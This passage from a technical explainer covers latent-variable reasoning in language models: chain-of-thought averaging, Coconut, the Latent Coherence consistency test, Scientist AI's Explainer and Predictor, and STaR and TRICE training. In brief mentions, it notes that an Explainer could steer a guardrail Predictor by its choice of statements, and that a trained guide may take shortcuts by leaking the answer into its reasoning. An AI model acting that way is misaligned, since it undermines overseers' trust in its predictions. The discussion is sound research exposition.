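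Neither study measures the full benefit of averaging over explanations. Sprague and colleagues generated one greedy chain per question, and they point out that a fair comparison would give both methods equal computation. In the 2022 experiments with PaLM-540B, a single chain did worse than a direct answer on two entailment tasks, while a vote over 40 chains did better. So a small or negative effect from one chain doesn't show that averaging over many would fail too.

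### When deliberation lowers accuracy

In the theorem of Prystawski and colleagues, averaging over the right intermediate steps never increases bias, because the theorem compares this averaging with a direct answer that contains no information. If the direct answer is already good, there is little bias to remove, and each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

*SyntaxBench* (2026) found that thinking before answering can hurt performance on tasks about the characters in a string. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.952 without its thinking mode and 0.886 with it. The drop was visible on palindromes, and parsing errors did not cause it. For Gemma4-31B, thinking made almost no difference on four tasks that the model could already do nearly perfectly. The effect of step-by-step work can therefore depend on the model, even in areas where such work sounds useful.

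Results on commonsense questions are also mixed. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with questions about social intent, where the literal reading is often wrong. It hurt on some trick questions about the scope of a phrase and about simple physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right and further thinking changed it to a wrong one.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models failed more often when they deliberated longer on theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what a person believes or intends. Hard questions may cause both long chains and wrong answers, but limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, which suggests that the length itself did some harm. The models also tended to start from the answer options and look for reasons to support one. Making them reason first and match the options afterwards helped. Averaging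 would probably not fix this habit if it affects most of the chains.

A 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, reports that accuracy commonly rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the fall to limits on a model's attention. One of the studies it discusses instead attributes the fall to errors that build up from step to step, and finds that more capable models do best with shorter chains of reasoning.

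### Several lines of reasoning in one hidden state

Sampling is necessary because a written chain has to choose one token at a time, and every later token depends on that choice. A model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes at each position, doesn't have to settle on one token. If it could carry several lines of reasoning at once, a single run might replace many samples. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how research on computing in hidden states has spread from reasoning to planning, memory and communication between models.

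*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut. Normally a model turns its last hidden state into a distribution over tokens, picks a token and uses it as the next input. Coconut instead feeds the hidden state, called a continuous thought, straight back in. Training starts with written chains of reasoning and replaces the first step with continuous thoughts, then the first two, and so on until only the answer is in words.

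Coconut was tested on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. Each puzzle gives a network of statements such as "every lempus is a rorpus", and the model must choose which of two categories something belongs to.

| Method (all with GPT-2) | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
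| Same training schedule, with pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Same training schedule, with no thoughts | 21.6 | 95.5 |

On ProsQA, nearly all of Coconut's advantage comes from gradually removing written steps during training, not from the continuous thoughts. The continuous thoughts do help on GSM8K, but a written chain of thought still works better.

Hao and colleagues also looked at what the thoughts might contain by making the model switch back to words partway through. In one puzzle, the most probable next category had a probability of only 0.33 after one thought. After two thoughts, a category on a different branch had 0.87. They interpret this as a breadth-first search, which keeps several branches open and drops the bad ones later. But these are probabilities for the next words, and an ordinary language model also spreads its probability over several tokens before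 it picks one, so the probabilities don't show that the model follows each branch to its end.

### A set of possibilities is not a marginal

Zhu, Hao and colleagues proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) that a hidden state can carry such a search. The task is to decide which of two nodes in a network is reachable from a starting node. In their construction, the thought after c steps is the sum of the vectors for all nodes reachable within c steps, rescaled to length one. At each step, the model finds every arrow that leaves one of these nodes and adds the node the arrow points to. It then filters out noise and makes all the weights equal.

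This requires no more steps than the longest of the shortest paths between nodes. With written tokens, the number of steps in the best known construction grows with the square of the number of nodes, though nobody has proved that written chains need that many.

Equal weights are enough to show which nodes are reachable, but they are not probabilities of explanations. Suppose the start leads to nodes a and b, a leads only to c, and b leads to c or d. A written chain that picks each next step at random ends at c with probability 0.75 and at d with probability 0.25. After two steps, the continuous thought gives the start, a, b, c and d equal weight, so it loses the information that c is more likely than d.

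In small models that Zhu and colleagues trained, the weights were less even, with higher weights for the newest nodes and the highest for those on the correct path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation of how training can produce such mixtures, based on a simplified two-layer model. Unequal weights could in principle be probabilities, but the task doesn't require them to match how often a written chain would take each path.

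### Does the superposition survive in language models?

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested whether models use these mixtures. They fine-tuned four pretrained models with Coconut, then removed the continuous thoughts. Accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one point. The final answer was already the most prominent category at the first thought, so the models seem to have found it while reading the question and then copied it forward.

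In models trained from scratch on a simplified version, by contrast, the thoughts gave weight to several possible next nodes. Removing the thoughts reduced a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. That is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two candidates, so the shortened input probably also disrupted the model's processing. Even so, these results support Zhu and colleagues' account for small models trained on this one task.

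The group also examined Soft Thinking, which needs no training and replaces each sampled token with an average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, this average was nearly identical to the vector of the most probable token. The weights had a mean entropy of 0.18 nats, roughly that of a 95-to-5 split between two tokens. When the researchers gave another pretrained model equal mixtures of random tokens, its final layers still produced something close to a single token.

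Even a well-preserved mixture would not generally give the marginal prediction. The marginal averages the predictions that follow from each token, while Soft Thinking averages the tokens first and makes one prediction from the result. The two agree if everything after the mixing is linear, but a transformer is nonlinear. ELV, the 2020 classifier, used a similar approximation when it averaged its explanation vectors.

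Researchers still disagree about whether hidden states can combine several chains of reasoning. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) trains hidden states to match the model's distribution over its vocabulary, and reports that they do combine several chains and shorten the reasoning by a factor of 2.7 to 5.5. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Coconut and Soft Thinking, so their negative results may not apply to this method.

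Coconut is also hard to describe formally as an average over explanations, because its thoughts involve no random choice. A given input always leads to the same thoughts, so the sum over z has a single term and the result is a direct answer with extra computation. That answer may come close to the average over written chains, but checking this would require comparing their label probabilities, since accuracy on puzzles with one right answer can't show it.

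### Blank positions and random thoughts

Diffusion language models come closer to a marginal. They start with a text full of blanks and fill them in over several steps. At each step, a standard model predicts a distribution for every blank but fills in only some of them. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) calls the others latent tokens, because computing predictions for them helps the model predict the blanks it does fill. In the paper, a version trained to predict each blank independently used about half the compute, but accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra logic puzzles.

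The ideal prediction for one blank is a marginal distribution. If two blanks must contain 1 and 2 in either order, the correct distribution for each blank gives both digits probability 1/2, which comes from summing the joint distribution over all values of the other blank. The version that predicts blanks independently has the same ideal prediction. Latent tokens help the model compute this distribution, but they don't list the alternatives and add them up. When a Sudoku has a unique solution, the correct marginal for each blank puts all the probability on one digit.

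*Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a probability distribution over hidden reasoning. Its model draws each continuous thought from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on what came before, and stops at each step with some probability. A complete sequence of thoughts can therefore serve as z, and averaging the answer distributions over sampled sequences would estimate a marginal in the formal sense.

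Training aims to make the probability of each sequence proportional to a reward:

reward = (answer quality) × exp(−c × number of thoughts)

Answer quality combines whether the answer is correct with how probable the correct answer is after those thoughts. The length penalty is set by c. Zou and colleagues call the target a posterior, but it leaves out the prior p(z|x) and favors short sequences, unlike the posterior over explanations.

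With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the method averaged 59.7% on three sets of mathematics and data problems, compared with 55.6% for the best earlier latent method and 39.2% for Coconut. The comparison with written chains is less convincing, because an eight-billion-parameter Llama scored only 19.2% with them on GSM8K-Aug, while Hao and colleagues got 42.9% from the much smaller GPT-2 on the closely related GSM8K.

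By default, Latent Thought Flow samples one sequence of thoughts and answers from it, so its prediction uses a single explanation instead of an average. Averaging over several sequences would add relatively few steps. On GSM8K-Aug, the smallest model used 3.3 latent steps per question, compared with 120 for a written explanation, so about 36 sampled sequences would take as many steps as one written explanation.

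## Whether direct and averaged predictions agree

Suppose someone asks a model directly how likely the kettle message is to be a complaint, and the model gives 0.75. In separate conversations, the same model gives the probability of each explanation and of a complaint under each one. These probabilities match the first kettle table, so they combine to 0.60. If exactly one of the three explanations is true, the law of total probability requires the two results to be equal. At least one of the model's answers must therefore be wrong, and its prediction depends on how the question is asked.

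This test only compares a model's answers with each other, so it needs no correct labels, but passing it doesn't show that either prediction is right. A model that put a complaint at 0.95 both directly and under every explanation would pass perfectly even if 0.95 were wrong, as long as its probabilities for the explanations added up to one.

### Two kinds of probability for an explanation

For a language model, the sum can mean two different things, and the notation of Zhou and colleagues helps to separate them. If π_θ stands for the probabilities that a model with parameters θ gives to text, the marginal prediction over its chains of thought is:

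P_θ(y|x) = Σ_z π_θ(z|x) π_θ(y|x,z)

The thinking marginal is the model's probability of an answer, averaged over possible explanations. The no-thinking probability, π_θ(y|x), is its probability of giving that answer directly. The model computes the no-thinking probability from a different prompt, and whether the two are equal is an open question. Zhou and colleagues train their models to raise the thinking marginal of correct answers. Their objective has no term for the no-thinking probability, so it doesn't require the two to agree.

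In this notation, π_θ(z|x) is the probability that the model writes z, whereas the kettle test used the model's stated probability that z is true. The two can differ in size. A model writes exactly one chain per run, so the probabilities of writing each possible chain sum to one. The probabilities that the explanations are true may not, since two claims about the customer could be true at once, or none could be.

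### Earlier tests

Complementation requires P(A) and P(not A) to add up to one, and the conjunction rule requires that "A and B" be no more probable than A alone. People often break the conjunction rule. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found similar violations in language models. They asked for each probability separately and combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero, such as P(A) − P(A and B) − P(A and not B). Giving the same cautious answer every time doesn't make a model coherent, since a model that answers 0.5 to every question gets −0.5 for this expression.

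In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) cite another evaluation in which models often violated complementation. Their own experiments suggest that arithmetic was already less of a problem for the better models of that time. They gave models a table of how often each combination of values occurred and asked for the most common value of one variable given the value of another. With 54 combinations, Qwen2.5-7B was right 60% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini was right every time.

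### A gap in one model's answers

*Latent Coherence*, published by Peter Potash in October 2026, applied the law of total probability to seven recent models. One item describes 300 batteries from two production lines. Technicians chose a slow or fast charging protocol for each battery, and the model is given the number that kept more than 80% of their capacity. It is then asked how likely a random battery would be to keep that much if it were assigned the slow protocol regardless of its line.

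Of the 196 batteries that the technicians charged slowly, 132 kept their capacity, or 67.35%. But 139 of those 196 came from the older line, where slow charging worked much better. Only 54% of all the batteries came from that line, so the correct calculation is:

0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605

DeepSeek V4-Pro gave all four numbers on the left correctly when asked for them one at a time. When asked for the result directly, it answered 0.6735, the raw rate among slowly charged batteries. The same sum gives 0.6735 if the older line gets a weight of 139/196, or 0.71, instead of 0.54. GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging on this item, answering 0.375 instead of 0.275. Here the sum was right and the direct answer was wrong, but one could not tell that from the gap alone.

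### The Latent Coherence experiments

The battery items were one of four families. In the others, the model had to infer something from records:

- whether a news source is careful or careless, from its track record
- which of three faults a machine has, from an inspection log
- whether one part of a longer claim is true, or whether a source reporting on it is careful, from several conflicting reports

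For the last family, Potash took claims from HoVer, a fact-checking data set, and replaced the real names with invented ones so that models couldn't answer from memory. Each of the three families came in a full version, which states every probability, and a qualitative version, which uses words such as "usually".

Each item gave the models a fixed list of two or three possible explanations, exactly one of which was true, instead of asking them to propose their own. One item asks whether a textile plant will close. The correct probability that a certain newspaper is careful is 0.258, and the plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it isn't, which gives 0.307 overall. Every question went to the model in a separate conversation, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

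Potash measured the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), so a change from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The battery gap was 0.30.

A gap can also arise because a model answers differently each time. To separate this noise from the persistent gap, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. For each item, he averaged the gap over the wordings and squared the result. He then took the mean of these squares over all items and subtracted a third of the variance between wordings, which is the noise left in an average of three. The square root of the result is the persistent gap.

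| Model | Mean gap (log-odds) | Mean gap (points) | Persistent gap (log-odds) | Error of direct answer | Error of sum | Sum closer to truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 47% |
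| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 44% |

(The errors are mean distances from the correct probability in log-odds. The table leaves out the battery items, where nearly all answers agreed.)

For the best two models, direct and averaged predictions differ by no more than two percentage points on average, though neither model is known to have been trained to make them match. GLM and Gemini have the same mean gap, but most of GLM's disappears when several wordings are averaged, while Gemini's remains. DeepSeek's predictions nearly match on most items but differ greatly on a few, which raises its persistent gap because squaring gives large gaps more weight. The persistent gaps of GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku are statistically distinguishable from zero, but their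 exact sizes are uncertain because the estimates rest on only 83 comparisons.

Most of the disagreement came from the harder items. No model had a mean gap above 0.055 on full versions of the source and fault questions, but on qualitative HoVer items the gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The direction of the gap on HoVer items also varied by model. Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give a higher probability directly than through the sum, as they would if they overestimated conjunctions, while Gemini tended to give a lower one. A single correction for all models would therefore make some of them worse.

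### Which figure was closer to the truth

Splitting the question into explanations did not generally improve accuracy. For every model, the sum was closer to the truth than the direct answer in fewer than half of the comparisons. This is only weak evidence that the sum is less accurate, because the two were within 0.1 log-odds of each other in 53 to 94 of the 130 comparisons, depending on the model.

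When the direct and averaged predictions differed by more than 0.5, the better one depended on the model. Gemini's averaged prediction was closer in 64% of these cases and Haiku's in 28%. DeepSeek's averaged predictions were inaccurate mainly because it assigned poor probabilities to the explanations. Those probabilities had a mean error of 1.06, compared with 0.63 for its probabilities of the answer given each explanation.

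The size of the gap was more useful as a warning. For every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, and direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had two to five times the mean error of those with a gap below 0.1. Part of this is guaranteed, because the gap can't exceed the two errors added together. If the figures are 0.5 apart, at least one must be off by 0.25 or more. A small gap gives no such guarantee in the other direction. Even where the figures agreed to within 0.1, the mean error of the direct answer was between 0.21 and 0.41, or about 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. (On qualitative items, some of this error comes from turning words like "usually" into numbers.)

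These results don't measure the gap between Zhou and colleagues' two quantities, because the models reasoned before every answer, including the "direct" one. This reasoning averaged 400 tokens for GPT and 16,900 for DeepSeek. The models could have worked through the explanations on their own, which may be why the direct and averaged figures agreed so well when an item stated every number. Longer reasoning on the same question did not make the difference between these figures smaller or larger.

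### Scientist AI's Explainer and Predictor

Potash designed the test with Scientist AI in mind, a proposal from LawZero and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Scientist AI as a safer alternative to AI agents. It would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates whether another system's action would cause harm. A guardrail whose probabilities changed with how someone split up the question would be seriously flawed.

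Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe two components, a generator that proposes hypotheses and a neutral estimator that judges them. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages over both instead of choosing one. The more formal account by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, calls the components the Explainer and the Predictor. The Predictor can answer a question directly or in four steps:

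1. The Explainer proposes a small set of statements that may bear on the question.
2. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system draws "true" or "false" accordingly.
3. The Predictor gives the probability of the answer, given those truth values.
4. The system repeats this, possibly with other statements, and averages the results.

When a question involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its statements. For the kettle message, one statement would be that the kettle arrived two weeks after the wedding. This separates what the customer wrote from what happened.

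Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor's direct answers to be fast but "potentially incoherent", and expect averaging to make them more coherent and more general. Their example is a mathematical conjecture, where a good proof sketch can justify more confidence than a direct guess. Intermediate steps help here in the same way as in the reasoning gap, by supplying links that a direct answer misses. The averaged answer agrees by construction with the probabilities used to compute it, but it may disagree with the answer computed from another set of statements.

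### How training penalizes inconsistency

The Predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior, written P_n. It starts from a broad prior over causal models of the world and updates on a fixed data set of n observations. If Q is the Predictor, the training objective J must satisfy:

J(Q) = 0 if Q = P_n, and J(Q) > 0 otherwise

The posterior is a probability distribution, so it obeys the law of total probability. A Predictor that breaks this law must differ from the posterior somewhere, so J is above zero. Bengio and colleagues add that an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion would also violate these constraints, and J would penalize it.

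Requiring a model to match the posterior is much stronger than requiring its direct and averaged predictions to agree. A penalty on the gap between the two predictions would be zero for a model that always answers 0.95, but J would be nonzero unless the posterior probability were 0.95 every time.

This property is a requirement for any future implementation. The paper doesn't commit to one formula for J, and it accepts that a real Predictor will never be perfectly consistent. The formal results on accuracy assume enough data and computing power, and they allow large errors on a shrinking share of questions. LawZero described the work as still under way in March 2026, and neither of the two 2026 papers reports how closely a trained Predictor's direct and averaged answers agree. The models in *Latent Coherence* weren't trained this way, so their results provide a baseline for the proposal but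 don't test it.

### When explanations overlap or leave something out

Potash's lists of possibilities were complete and had no overlaps, but a list generated by a model may be incomplete and have overlaps. Suppose a model generates two explanations for the kettle message, that the kettle was a wedding present and that the customer wants to return it. Both could be true. These invented numbers cover every combination.

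| What is true | Probability | Probability of "complaint" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Only the wedding present | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Only the return | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.63 |

The wedding present has a total probability of 0.60, and a complaint has probability 0.85 if that explanation is true. The return has a total probability of 0.40, and a complaint has probability 0.725 if that explanation is true. A system that treats the two as a complete list of alternatives computes 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.725 = 0.80, which is far from 0.63. The sum counts the case where both are true twice and leaves out the case where neither is. These cases happen to be equally likely here, so the weights still add up to one, and checking their total would not catch the mistake.

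Scientist AI's design avoids this particular error, because it asks whether each statement is true or false. Two statements then give four combinations, exactly one of which holds. Even a single statement is enough. Splitting only on whether the kettle was a wedding present gives

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.63

where 0.30 is the probability of a complaint if it was not a present. That figure already averages over the return and every explanation nobody proposed. The Predictor has to supply it directly, so an incomplete list doesn't break the formula, but it leaves part of the problem to the kind of direct judgment that averaging was meant to improve.

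This also limits how much freedom the Explainer can safely have. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that misleading arguments from the generator do no harm as long as a neutral estimator evaluates them. This is correct for a perfectly coherent Predictor, because every set of statements leads to the same answer and a poor choice only wastes computation. But if the Predictor is incoherent, its answer depends on which statements it is given, so an Explainer that favors certain statements can change the result without stating anything false.

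Some explanations may be missing because the system can't put them into words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal representations could contain beliefs that never appear in the Explainer's output, and that their design only partly solves this problem.

### Poor probabilities for the explanations

A complete list isn't much use if its probabilities are wrong, as they often were for DeepSeek. In Scientist AI, the Predictor learns these probabilities during training, although the data rarely show directly whether a proposed statement is true. Bengio and colleagues expect the probability of a statement to be constrained by how much the statement explains. For example, if a compound has a certain property, that could explain measurements, articles and remarks by many different people, so a wrong probability for the property would fit this evidence badly.

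The argument is plausible for facts that leave many traces, but less convincing for the private intentions of one customer who wrote one message. Bengio and colleagues present it as an assumption to test. They suggest checking whether the Predictor's answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation and are consistent with contradictions and entailments. Most of these checks again compare the Predictor's answers with each other, so a wrong probability that is consistent across wordings would pass them.

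### When agreement spreads an error

Training a model to make its two predictions agree can also make the better one worse. Suppose the only penalty is the squared difference between DeepSeek's two answers about the batteries, 0.6735 and 0.605. The penalty pushes them toward each other with equal force, so if they respond equally, they meet at about 0.64. The direct answer improves, but the correct sum gets worse, and the two answers no longer show the disagreement that signaled an error.

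The defense of Scientist AI is that its objective also depends on the data, so agreeing on 0.64 would still be penalized. This works well when the data settle the answer, as the battery counts do. When the question is about a hidden intention, the evidence may be too weak to correct a mistake that both predictions share before training ends.

Another option is to allow corrections in only one direction. Bengio and colleagues describe one possible objective in which beliefs that explain past data shape predictions about the future, but errors in those predictions cannot change the explanatory beliefs. They do this for safety, to prevent the system from adjusting its beliefs for the sake of their effects. A similar rule could train the direct answer to match the sum without changing the sum. In the cases with large gaps in *Latent Coherence*, this would probably help Gemini, whose sums were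 usually closer to the truth, and harm Haiku, whose direct answers were usually closer.

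## Learning from labels alone by inferring the explanations

Employees who file a customer's message as a complaint rarely write down why, so a shop can have thousands of labeled messages and no explanations. Most question-answering data sets also contain questions and answers without explanations. A model can still learn to explain from such data if training raises the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the correct label averaged over possible explanations.

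### The gradient of the marginal likelihood

Training moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises ln p(y|x) fastest. That direction is the gradient, written ∇. The gradient of ln f is ∇f / f, so

∇ ln p(y|x) = Σ_z ∇p(z,y|x) / p(y|x)

The same rule lets us replace ∇p(z,y|x) with p(z,y|x) ∇ ln p(z,y|x). By Bayes' rule, p(z,y|x) / p(y|x) is the posterior over explanations, which gives

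∇ ln p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x,y) ∇ ln p(z,y|x)

Each ∇ ln p(z,y|x) is the gradient that ordinary training would use if someone had written explanation z next to the label. The formula averages these gradients and weights each explanation by its posterior probability. For the kettle message, filed as a complaint, the late wedding present gets a weight of 0.75, the friendly confirmation 0.10 and the return 0.15. (The rule for RAG's retriever, posterior minus prior, is the same gradient expressed in retrieval scores.)

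One sample from the posterior is enough for an unbiased estimate of this gradient, but a model that writes from left to right can't draw one directly. It can instead use rejection sampling, writing an explanation and a label from the text alone and keeping the explanation only if the label is correct. The kept explanations follow the posterior exactly.

Rejection sampling takes 1/p(y|x) attempts on average, which is fewer than two for the kettle message but 100 for a question the model gets right 1% of the time. It doesn't work when the output is free text. *Recon* (2026), a method for inferring the reasons behind a user's actions, rules it out because each action is written in natural language. *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization* (Lee, Kveton and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the main challenge in this kind of training is choosing the distribution from which to sample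 explanations.

### STaR and its greedy explanations

STaR, the 2022 method of Zelikman and colleagues, makes this choice in a simple way:

1. Show the model about ten questions with explanations. It then greedily writes an explanation and an answer for every training question.
2. Keep the explanations that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, mark the correct answer in the prompt and ask again. Keep the new explanation if it ends in that answer.
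4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, without the hints, and repeat from step 1 with the new model.

STaR reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. The same model scored 12.5 points lower when trained to answer directly, and a directly trained model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for direct training on 10,000 examples.

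STaR has two flaws as a way of sampling from the posterior. First, greedy generation yields only one explanation per question, even if many others would also lead to the answer. Second, the explanations generated with a hint come from a different distribution, because including the answer in the prompt changes what the model writes.

### TRICE, step by step

TRICE, the method of Phan and colleagues, stays closer to the posterior. It keeps a memory of one explanation for every training example.

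1. Fill the memory. The model usually writes these first explanations from a prompt that contains the answer.
2. Pick a small batch of examples. For each one, the current model writes a new explanation from the question alone, sampled at random.
3. If the new explanation ends in the correct answer, it replaces the one in memory. Otherwise the old one stays.
4. Skip any example whose stored explanation is still wrong.
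5. Adjust the parameters to make the other stored explanations more probable, and return to step 2.

Step 3 is rejection sampling with a fallback. It is also a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, a random process whose samples approach a chosen distribution as it runs. The general rule replaces the stored explanation z with the new one z̃ with probability

min(1, p(y|x,z̃) / p(y|x,z))

If every explanation fully determines its answer, this means accepting correct explanations and rejecting wrong ones. The explanations of the kettle message don't fully determine the answer, so the general rule applies. If the memory holds the late wedding present and the model proposes the friendly confirmation, the proposal replaces it with probability 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22. If the memory holds the friendly confirmation and the model proposes the late wedding present, the replacement always happens. If the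 parameters stayed fixed, the memory would in the long run hold the three explanations 75%, 10% and 15% of the time, which are their posterior probabilities.

In practice the parameters keep changing, so the memory lags behind the current posterior. The lag is worst for hard questions, where a replacement comes only once every 1/p(y|x) attempts.

The gradient in step 5 is also noisy, because it depends on which explanation happens to be in memory. TRICE reduces the noise with a control variate, a random quantity that averages zero and tends to rise and fall with the noise. The gradient of ln p(z̃|x) has this property when the model itself draws z̃, since its probabilities always sum to one. TRICE subtracts β times this gradient, where β is an estimate of how often new explanations are correct:

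| New explanation | Weight of the stored explanation | Weight of the new explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, so it enters the memory | – | 1 − β |
| Wrong | 1 | −β |

With β = 0.9, another correct solution barely changes the model, while a wrong one triggers a nearly full-strength update that makes it less probable. The method therefore learns from wrong explanations too, and the gradient noise approaches zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy on its training questions. For each example, TRICE estimates β from the others in the batch, because including the example's own result would bias the gradient.

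### TRICE, STaR and rejection sampling compared

Phan and colleagues tested these methods with PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They kept its weights fixed and trained only a short series of vectors placed before the prompt. They evaluated on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of 27 difficult tasks, most of which had only 150 training examples. Each vote used 40 explanations.

| Training method | BBH, one greedy chain | BBH, vote | GSM8K, one greedy chain | GSM8K, vote |
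|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 70.4 | – | 19.4 | – |
| Human-written explanations | – | – | 58.6 | 73.8 |
| STaR | 62.0 | 62.1 | 53.5 | 60.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 87.0 |
| TRICE without control variate | 67.8 | 68.0 | 72.8 | 81.5 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 73.1 | 74.7 | 82.3 |

STaR did worse than training on direct answers on BBH, probably because it memorized its own explanations. It trains for many steps on one fixed set before it writes new ones. By the end, its loss on a whole explanation was below 0.06 nats on every BBH task, so the model typically reproduced the stored text word for word with a probability above 94%. Greedy generation then returns the same explanations in the next round, and questions without a correct explanation stay unsolved. STaR found valid explanations for 91.6% of the BBH training examples and TRICE for 98.8%. (STaR's objective also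 gives hard questions little weight, a property it shares with reinforcement learning on expected reward.)

TRICE can only reinforce explanations that the model already writes occasionally. On a BBH task with multi-step arithmetic, it scored 2% when its prompt contained model-generated explanations. With three human-written examples in the prompt, it scored 59%, compared with 49% for direct training.

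For rejection sampling, the group drew four explanations per question and trained on the correct ones. To keep the computation per step equal, they cut the number of questions per batch to a quarter, which they argue slows training, worsens the final result, or both. On BBH, rejection sampling finished 7.8 points below TRICE. On GSM8K, its training accuracy rose much more slowly, but it surprisingly finished 4.7 points ahead, so their argument holds there for speed but not for final accuracy. Rejection sampling may have finished ahead because it always trains on fresh posterior samples, while TRICE often reuses old ones.

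Averaging over explanations at prediction time can still help a model trained on such an average. Voting added 7.6 points to TRICE's score on GSM8K, but almost nothing on BBH.

### Guides and tighter bounds

Sampling explanations at random is wasteful when few of them lead to the correct answer. The alternative, used in ELV, is to sample them from a guide, a distribution q(z|x,y) that is conditioned on the answer as well as the input. ELV's lower bound is below ln p(y|x) by KL(q ‖ p(z|x,y)), the divergence of the guide from the posterior.

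Zhou and colleagues tighten the bound by drawing K explanations from the guide and averaging before taking the logarithm:

ln p(y|x) ≥ E ln ( (1/K) Σ_k p(z_k,y|x) / q(z_k|x,y) )

Here E is the expected value over the guide's samples. The ratios inside the sum are importance weights, which correct for explanations that the guide generates too often or too rarely. If a guide generated the three kettle explanations equally often, their weights would be 1.35, 0.18 and 0.27. Rescaling these to add up to one gives 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, which are the posterior probabilities again.

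More samples bring the bound closer to the true value, which is −0.511 for the kettle message. If the guide is the same as the prior, the bound is −0.695 with one sample, −0.596 with two and about −0.525 with ten.

Training the guide is harder than using it. Raising the one-sample bound minimizes the reverse KL, KL(q ‖ posterior), which is estimated from the guide's own samples. The forward KL, KL(posterior ‖ q), swaps the two distributions and penalizes different mistakes. A guide that always proposed the late wedding present would have a reverse KL of just 0.288 nats, because that explanation is probable under the posterior. Its forward KL would be infinite, because it never proposes two other explanations that have nonzero posterior probability.

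In pilot experiments, Zhou and colleagues saw unexpected behavior when they trained the guide with the reverse KL. They warn that such a guide may collapse into shortcuts, such as leaking the answer into the reasoning, so they use the forward KL instead. The reasoning model writes chains without seeing the answer, and each chain is weighted by how often it leads to a correct answer. The guide, which does see the answer, learns to reproduce the weighted chains. It therefore imitates reasoning that someone could produce without knowing the answer.

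The full procedure starts from 16,710 mathematics and programming problems. An initial model and a guide learn from this data, and the guide then writes eight responses per problem. A final model trains on the original chains and the guide's highest-weighted response to each problem. The baseline trains on the original chains alone.

| Starting model | Tests | Baseline | With the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
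| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 51.35 | 55.72 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Code, science and general knowledge | 40.40 | 46.12 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 58.54 | 62.77 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Code, science and general knowledge | 49.46 | 54.69 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics | 70.34 | 72.01 |

When the guide for the 4B model didn't receive the answer hint, the mathematics average fell to 48.18, below the baseline. Every problem came with a long chain of thought from a stronger model, so this is not learning from labels alone. The experiment shows that a guide can improve on existing explanations, which is easier than finding them from scratch.

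### Training a sampler for the posterior

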